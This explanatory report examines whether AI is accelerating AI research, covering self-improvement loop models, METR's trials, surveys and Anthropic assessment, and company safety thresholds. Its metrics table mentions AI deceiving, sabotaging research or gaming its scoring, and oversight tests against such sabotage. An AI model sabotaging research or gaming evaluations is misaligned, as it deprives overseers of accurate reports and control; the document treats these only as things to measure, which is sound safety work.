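AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition with three factors:

(software progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

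Each factor is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They estimate the first factor as 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For the third they use Epoch AI's capability index. Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) has raised a model's score by about 6.5 points, so a doubling is worth about 4.5 points. The product is therefore

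1 × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5

and it exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Over 4.5 points, 15% a point compounds to roughly a doubling of effort, so this is the same condition as in the simple case.

The middle factor is the least known. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, and the product is

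1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

This is below the line, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour counts for half, a fourfold uplift doubles research effort, and the gain per point is 4.4%.

Still, the conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. The highest of the collected estimates of software progress is tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With that number, the first factor is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to between 7% and 8% a point, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than it used to, the first factor is lower than the value based on historical figures.

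An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. Lifland and colleagues argue that recent index points must have added more uplift than earlier ones. If uplift went from 4 to 10, as Cotra's figure would imply, and labour counts for half of research effort, the gain would exceed 15% per point as long as the index rose by less than about three points over that time. The calibration is therefore decent evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over the whole period since early 2025, but weak evidence about whether it was doing so by late 2026.

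### Scarce chips and uneven progress

Limited compute for experiments can make a self-improvement loop slow down when it would otherwise speed up. In the case above, r is 1.5 and successive doublings of software efficiency take 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. If research effort instead depends equally on labour and experiment compute, and experiment compute is fixed, doubling the AI labour multiplies effort by only √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling of software efficiency still needs 1.59 times as much effort as the one before, so the doublings take 12, 13.5, 15.1 and 17 months.

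The effect is stronger if labour is a poor replacement for experiments, and weaker if more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to use price changes to estimate how well one can replace the other was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

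Limited training compute could also slow the loop. Some software improvements only help in very large training runs, and there is evidence that much of the progress so far has come from such improvements. Better algorithms would then add little until someone built more data centres. But researchers may have found large-scale improvements because they were working at a large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work with fewer chips.

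AI is also likely to speed up some parts of the work more than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the compute needed to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Making it a thousand times as efficient raises the factor only to about 2. Some processes also have a limit of their own. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Such a spurt could look like the start of a self-improvement loop and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process.

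AI will probably first speed up the parts of AI research where results are easy to check. It is easy to verify that a program runs faster, but judging a new model design can require a large training run. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they found cheap improvements at first but reached a plateau after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

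The loop could also run without improving most other work, since it only requires AI to get better at finding improvements in AI software. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover methods that help with everything else.

Money can strengthen the loop, because better models bring in revenue or investment that pays for more chips and data, which improve the models further. This can raise the total above the threshold even if software improvements alone would not. The process is slower than improving software because data centres take time to build, and local opposition has already led to the cancellation of some projects.

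### Delays and harder problems

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the same condition in a form that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = (research gain × share that gets through) / rate of hardening

The research gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity. The share that gets through is the part of that gain that remains after testing, review and training and reaches the next model. The rate of hardening is how much harder the improvement makes further progress.

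Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 30%, the company achieves half of that gain, and further progress becomes 20% harder. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 0.30 / 0.20 = 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over successive models. If the company reviews AI-written work more efficiently and achieves 80% of the gain, the number is 1.2 and the effect grows. People can stay heavily involved in both cases, because the number depends on how much they slow the work down.

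The time it takes to build each new model limits how fast the effect can grow, but does not affect whether the reproduction number is above or below 1. With a reproduction number of 1.2, even a company with unlimited research capacity would need almost four development cycles for the effect to double. That is about 23 months if a cycle takes six months, and half that if it takes three.

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds everything up but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. A company can therefore progress very fast without a self-sustaining loop. It can also cross the threshold for such a loop without anyone noticing, because the effect is small at first. A steeper benchmark curve does not show whether a company has crossed it. Better evidence would be a finding, over several generations of models, that each gain in AI's research ability produces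 a larger one.

In this model, the self-improvement loop eventually stops because problems keep getting harder, at least until someone finds a new approach. Burtsev simulated loops of different strengths, placing AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence four-fifths of the way.

| Strength of the loop | When it sustains itself | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
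|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | Never | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | Never | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | Briefly, before AGI | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | From the start until after AGI | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | From the start until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev based the 24 years on surveys of experts and chose the other values to show the range of possible outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts, and comparing the rows is more useful. A loop that never sustains itself still makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. A brief, weak spell above the line shortens the wait between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to 12, and the progress made during that spell remains after the loop falls back below the line.

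The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements, so neither could sustain a loop alone. If each also gets 0.5 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the pair's reproduction number is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three research groups that shared their advances took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while three laboratories that were more closed took 6.1 years, even though the open groups put in 20% less research effort. He picked those numbers for illustration too, and nobody has measured how much one company's research speeds up another's.

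## Evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research

How close AI research is to a self-sustaining loop depends on how much of the work AI does and how much faster models improve as a result. Outsiders can rarely observe either, so researchers have tried to estimate them with tests, experiments, surveys and, at Anthropic, eleven weeks of access to internal data. The results range from a slowdown for programmers to a rough doubling of the pace of progress, but much of that spread comes from differences in when the researchers measured and what they measured.

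### Fourteen metrics

Most existing data come from benchmarks, which test what AI could do in research, not what it does there. To fill this gap, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics and sorts them into four kinds by data collection method.

| Kind | Metric | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Research evaluations | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or picking an idea to test |
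| Experimental | Comparisons with people | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks |
| Experimental | Oversight tests | How often a company's checks catch an AI that someone has told to sabotage research |
| Experimental | Misalignment evaluations | How prone AI is to deceive, sabotage or game its scoring |
| Experimental | Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given score needs each year |
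| Survey | Staff views | How much researchers think AI helps them |
| Survey | High-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a large training run |
| Operational | Time allocation | How researchers divide their hours, as logged by software |
| Operational | Oversight retrospectives | How much AI-made work has defects, and when they came to light |
| Operational | Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research |
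| Organisational | Headcount | The number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance |
| Organisational | Compute distribution | How the company divides its chips among activities |
| Organisational | Capital share | Compute spending as a percentage of all research spending |
| Organisational | Permission lists | What AI may do without a person's approval |

Four of these (the oversight tests, misalignment evaluations, retrospectives and incidents) are only about oversight. Chan and colleagues included them because automation could make research harder to supervise. When agents write far more code, a team has far more to review, although the agents could also free people to review it.

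How researchers divide their time is one of the most informative metrics of research speed. Software would classify what is on their screens, and a steady shift from writing code and running experiments to directing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation. Time spent coding is much less informative on its own, because Kwa's formulas give almost the same uplift whether researchers now spend almost none of their time coding or almost all of it. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and a change in company priorities could alter how researchers spend their time without any automation.

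The capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes to compute rather than salaries, should rise as companies replace researchers with chips. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers, a capital share of 75%. If AI takes over half of the researchers' work and the company moves $1 billion from salaries to chips, the share rises to 87.5%. But it would also rise to 87.5% if the company kept every researcher and spent $14 billion on compute because it wanted a bigger model. The share could even fall during automation. If AI makes good researchers more valuable and a bidding war doubles their pay, it drops from 75% to 60%.

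Headcount has the same weakness. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, as long as some steps still need them, so a company could keep hiring researchers until it no longer needs any. The distribution of compute is harder to misread, because running AI for a company's own staff is a different use of chips from training the next model. OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding, which is clear evidence of use but doesn't show how much the use achieved.

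Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring progress, but some improvements produce larger efficiency gains at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger. A company that adopted transformers and then bought more chips for larger training runs would see the measured advantage quadruple without anyone having a new idea. The metric also doesn't show whether a person or an AI found the improvement.

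### Research benchmarks and their ceiling

The existing research benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and cover the choice of which ideas to pursue much less. However, Chan and colleagues mention an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts.

The bigger problem by 2026 was that models were scoring near the maximum on the tests. According to a post quoted by LessWrong forum user wunan, Anthropic described all of its AI research evaluations as close to saturation in one of its system cards (the reports that accompany its new models), so the tests did very little to rule out a dramatic acceleration. That seems right, since only low scores could have ruled it out.

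Comparisons with people are also becoming less useful for measuring models. In METR's November 2026 tests, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had recruited for coding and optimisation tasks, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper mentions the difficulty of measurement. Once a model beats everyone in the comparison group, the test can only give a lower bound on its ability. Evaluators can write harder tasks, but those cost more and take longer to check, and some of the remaining work has no agreed right answer.

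### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because people do their real work, with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had sped them up, overestimating the time it saved by about 40 percentage points on average.

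This is now a historical result about the tools of early 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

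In February 2026, METR said that even these weak results were unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

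A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9.5 hours and the other two to 1 hour, so the total falls from 100 hours to

(8 × 9.5) + (2 × 1) = 78

That is a saving of 22%. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, though it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected.

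METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed to the dropout. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the group without AI.

METR has considered shorter and better-paid trials, and trials with fixed tasks. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout the trial would stop them from picking tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit the keenest users. A trial of this design becomes less reliable as AI improves, which makes it less useful as an indicator of AI progress.

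### What workers and companies report

Surveys are cheap to run and don't require participants to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about speed and value separately because AI can save a lot of time on work that has little value.

The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were much lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. In one version, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as one month's work with it. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, a team would need as a replacement. When respondents were asked about three dates, the medians were 1.3 times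 for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the most enthusiastic users may have been the most likely to respond. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

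The change in respondents' estimates may be more reliable than their level. The estimates rose about 54%, from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026, and that ratio is unaffected if people exaggerated by the same factor in both years. The first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that developers worked at about 0.84 times their usual speed with AI. A 54% increase from 0.84 gives about 1.3 for March 2026. This correction is rough because the trial measured speed, not value, and used different people, but 1.3 times would be a much smaller effect than most respondents described.

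Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff. The surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the later one for Mythos had 130, polled on Slack. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said the report's survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it.

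Anthropic's count of merged code was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This measure covers actual work inside a leading developer, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and includes people who might decline to join a study. But it measures quantity, and in METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines with AI yet took longer to finish. Kwa (2026) converts the eightfold rise into an uplift of about 2.5, but presents the assumptions as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

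Even a correct uplift figure would not reveal whether models are improving faster. That requires looking at the models.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

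METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain and that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described development as about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's baseline is an average over the 19 months before the change, not the pace in November 2025.

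The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, between them report these results:

| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
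| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains once METR has chosen a method. The range in the third row comes from changing the method, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration. An interval that excludes 1 is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. METR used Anthropic's scores for these models instead of testing them itself. It dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts unreleased and public models on the same timeline, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains.

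A one-off jump in a growth rate can also look like a lasting acceleration. Mythos, a new family of larger models that Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, could have caused such a jump. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and jumps once by an extra 8, it gains 23 points over the twelve months that include the jump. That is about 1.5 times the usual gain, although the underlying pace has not changed.

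dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test this idea. A jump alone did not fit the scores, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. On that reading Anthropic did speed up, by somewhat less than 1.9 times. The analysis is informal and the data points are few, but the difference matters for forecasts, because a jump does not repeat every year and a steeper slope keeps adding to the total.

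The 1.4 in the last row of the table is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its apparent acceleration an artifact of the starting point. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor measure of the field's actual progress. METR could not determine which explanation is right, so the 1.4 is a reason to lower estimates of the speedup slightly.

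All of these figures come from benchmark scores. Several of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, and METR is uncertain how such scores relate to broader abilities.

### Whether AI caused it

Larger training runs produce better models, so growth in training compute could also explain an acceleration in progress, but only if the yearly growth factor goes up. A company that multiplies its training compute by the same factor every year should see steady progress.

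Training compute would have to grow much faster than usual to double the pace of AI progress by itself. Suppose that better software and more training compute each supply half of normal progress, and that compute normally triples every year. To double the overall pace, compute would have to contribute three times as much as usual, which means growing by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in a year. METR had Anthropic's records of the compute used in each part of training, so a change on that scale would have been hard to miss. Both Bot Mutiny and Lorica report that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speedup.

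With that explanation ruled out, METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The estimate rests largely on interviews and internal analyses, most of which Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. The 80% applies only to the autumn of 2026, because METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

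According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

METR's check on training compute doesn't cover the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli counts the extra experiment chips separately, so he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He uses a formula in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. If the two grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the extra software progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

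Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips if AI had not made its researchers faster, so someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for predicting what would happen if Anthropic could no longer get more chips, since AI would keep writing experiments but the company could not run them all.

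Readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, so two facts that METR disclosed are relevant to how much weight its judgment can carry. Halfway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Neither fact suggests that the main estimate is wrong.

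Anthropic's own estimates provide some support for METR's assessment. Mowshowitz reports that six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in Anthropic's private August risk report. But these figures draw on much of the same internal data as METR's assessment, so they don't independently confirm it.

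### An earlier acceleration with another cause

The pace of AI progress, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, had roughly doubled once before, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI could do little research. The timing suggests that the cause was a new way of training models, in which they learn to reason at length by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI analyzed the acceleration using several measures of capability and different sets of models, such as only those that set a record or only the main releases from three developers.

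Soon after the assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used this history to challenge METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). When the index is split by company, almost all of the 2024 acceleration is OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible in public scores alone. So each company has sped up about twofold once, rather than the leading edge of the field speeding up twofold twice. Perhaps Anthropic was just late in training reasoning models on a large scale.

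This is a strong objection because it explains the timing and size of both breaks with one known cause. It also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, since OpenAI's faster growth would already be part of the earlier trend. However, Anthropic had released a model that could reason at length by February 2025, months before its break, so the explanation works only if large-scale training came much later than the method.

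METR's account overlaps with nostalgebraist's for late 2025, when METR also suspects causes other than AI, but the two differ on 2026. A new training method should change the slope of the scores once and then produce a fairly straight line, as it did at OpenAI. If AI is causing the acceleration, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless problems get harder at the same rate. One year of scores is too little to tell which is happening. Claude Fable 5.2's record in November was about five months ahead of the field's trend since 2024. This is a first hint that progress at the frontier is speeding up again, but a single model can be ahead of a trend for many reasons.

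The interviews are the best argument for METR's side because, unlike a graph, they let people who run the research describe which work AI had taken over and what they could now do that they couldn't before. But those people could be wrong, as the developers in the 2025 trial were, and Anthropic's staff have more reason than most to believe in their own tools.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

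Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

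If the report is accurate, the share of code that AI writes is a poor indicator of acceleration, because AI came to write most of the code at Google DeepMind while the pace of research stayed the same. The report would also weaken any claim that the whole industry has sped up as much as Anthropic. The two companies may use AI differently or have different bottlenecks, and they use different internal indexes. Google DeepMind's index is a self-assessment. METR brought in outside staff to examine Anthropic's, but they worked with scores that Anthropic supplied.

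In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. This could be consistent with the steady index if AI is doing a growing share of the work but only just making up for problems getting harder. Without AI, the index might have slowed down. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, or one of the two statements may have been slanted for its audience. A steady index over many months is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it doesn't measure how fast the company would have moved without AI.

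For Anthropic, an acceleration of 2 compares the company's current pace with an earlier one, when researchers already had some help from AI and may have had easier problems. Isolating AI's contribution would require comparing Anthropic today with an otherwise identical company without AI, but nobody can observe such a company.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters in 2025 generally thought it unlikely that AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029. Roughly three years before that date, METR put the acceleration at about twofold in its central estimate, with threefold at the edge of what it considers plausible. This estimate can't settle whether the forecasts were too cautious, because the forecasters used a different measure of progress and METR's figure covers only one company's benchmark scores.

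Mowshowitz notes that in a more recent forecast, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Both expectations were too low if the true figure is near 2, but Greenblatt was about right if it is near 1.3, which would not have surprised METR.

Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on the measure and baseline chosen. METR's time horizon now doubles about every 110 days, or 3.6 months. That is about 1.9 times as fast as the 207-day doubling time in the original study, the same acceleration as for Anthropic's index. But it is only about 1.2 times as fast as the 131 days METR measured on its revised tasks for models released since 2023. Both comparisons mix different sets of tasks, and they cover the whole field instead of one company. Anyone scoring the 2025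 forecasts would first have to choose a measure and the baseline years.

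## Thresholds that are meant to trigger action

The choice of measure and baseline matters most when a company has promised to act on the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published thresholds for AI that speeds up its own development. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, but its policy did not require it to stop or slow down.

### The parts of a threshold

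A working threshold has six parts:

- a quantity to measure, such as the yearly gain on a capability index
- a value, such as twice the normal gain
- a baseline period, which fixes what counts as normal
- a judge, who decides whether the company has reached the value
- a safety margin, so that the alarm comes early enough to act on
- a consequence, which is what the company then has to do

If any part of a threshold's definition is vague, the company can decide afterwards what it promised. Suppose its models gained 15 index points in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 32 in 2026. The 2026 gain is 2.1 times the 2024 gain but only 1.6 times the 2025 gain, so whether it crosses a threshold of 2 depends on the baseline. A baseline that moves forward each year is worse, because it can miss a steady acceleration. If the gains are 15, 24 and 38 points, each is about 1.6 times the one before, so the threshold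 is never reached even though the last gain is about 2.5 times the first.

The table compares the speed-up threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as effective 8 July 2026, with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI ("Critical" level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
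| Quantity | Rate of progress in overall AI capability | Time needed to improve models by one generation | Rate of AI progress |
| Value | Twice the baseline | One-fifth of the baseline time, for several months | Substantially above the baseline |
| Baseline | Fastest extended pace before AI contributed much | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Judge | The company, with final decisions by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
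| Safety margin | Expected progress counts as well as observed progress | A lower "High" level comes first | Tests with earlier alert levels |
| Consequence | Security, monitoring and reporting measures | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger protection of weights and a reviewed safety case |

OpenAI's 2025 threshold has the toughest consequence, but it is also set much higher. In OpenAI's example, the step from its o1 model to o3 would have to take only four weeks. A company working at twice the 2024 pace would need about ten weeks for that step, so it could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

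All three companies also have a threshold for full automation. Anthropic's is AI that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's is a superhuman research scientist agent, which it calls a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one. Google DeepMind's is AI that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

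### What Anthropic means by a doubling

Anthropic's speed-up threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it previously sustained over at least three generations of models. Progress must also be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect. It must be plausible that the doubling is largely due to AI doing research or engineering, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

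In Anthropic's example of doubling, training compute triples in a normal year and better methods let each chip do three times as much, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, and effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. At 1.5 times the normal rate, it would grow 9^1.5 = 27 times.

The condition about causes is easy to meet. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and Tadepalli attributes less than half, but on either estimate it is at least plausible that AI is a large part of the cause. Whether the threshold is met therefore depends mostly on the size of the speed-up.

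Anthropic has changed this part of its policy repeatedly. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI research and stopped treating the ability to self-replicate as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it split the research threshold in two, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatic acceleration. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold again in April and July, acknowledging that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

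In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research twice as productive but problems became so much harder that models improved no faster than before. This rule is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of a self-improvement loop. But it would exempt a company like Google DeepMind, which reported a steady pace while AI wrote most of its code, even if the company came to depend on AI for nearly all its research.

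### The February report

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's attempts to judge how close its models were to fully automating research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close, so the risk from automated research was very low. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same unanimous result as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%,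 or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on the worrying answers corrects overestimates of the model's abilities and leaves underestimates in place. The survey also told employees that it would help to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

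METR's other main criticism was that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it. This would have been a problem even with a perfect survey. In METR's example, AI does all the programming, experiments and analysis while people choose the overall direction. A company in that position could truthfully report that it still needed its researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its evidence was too weak to support it. The review also came late, on 27 April, and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

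### The August report

By August the question was whether Anthropic had already doubled its pace. In the public version of its next risk report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in private, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its unpublished central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

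METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In the example about effective compute, that would mean growth of 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times for an acceleration of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold.

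The public statement was true of the central estimate, but it hid how close the decision was. Suppose the estimate was about as uncertain as METR's later assessment, which had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the error is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.33, and an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat. Someone with access to the private report would have seen nearly even odds, but a reader of the public one could reasonably have concluded that the company was safely below the threshold.

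### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic changed its position within about a week in November. The company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

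On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company now said it had met the threshold. It cited its general pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", and said the decision did not rest on observations of its current models.

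Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this by counting expected progress. A threshold based only on observed progress triggers action late. If a company's pace doubles on 1 January, its average over the previous twelve months is only 1.5 times the old pace in July and does not reach twice that pace until the following January.

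### What the declaration required

Anthropic's original 2023 policy might have required a company in this position to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed that commitment in its rewrite of 24 February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

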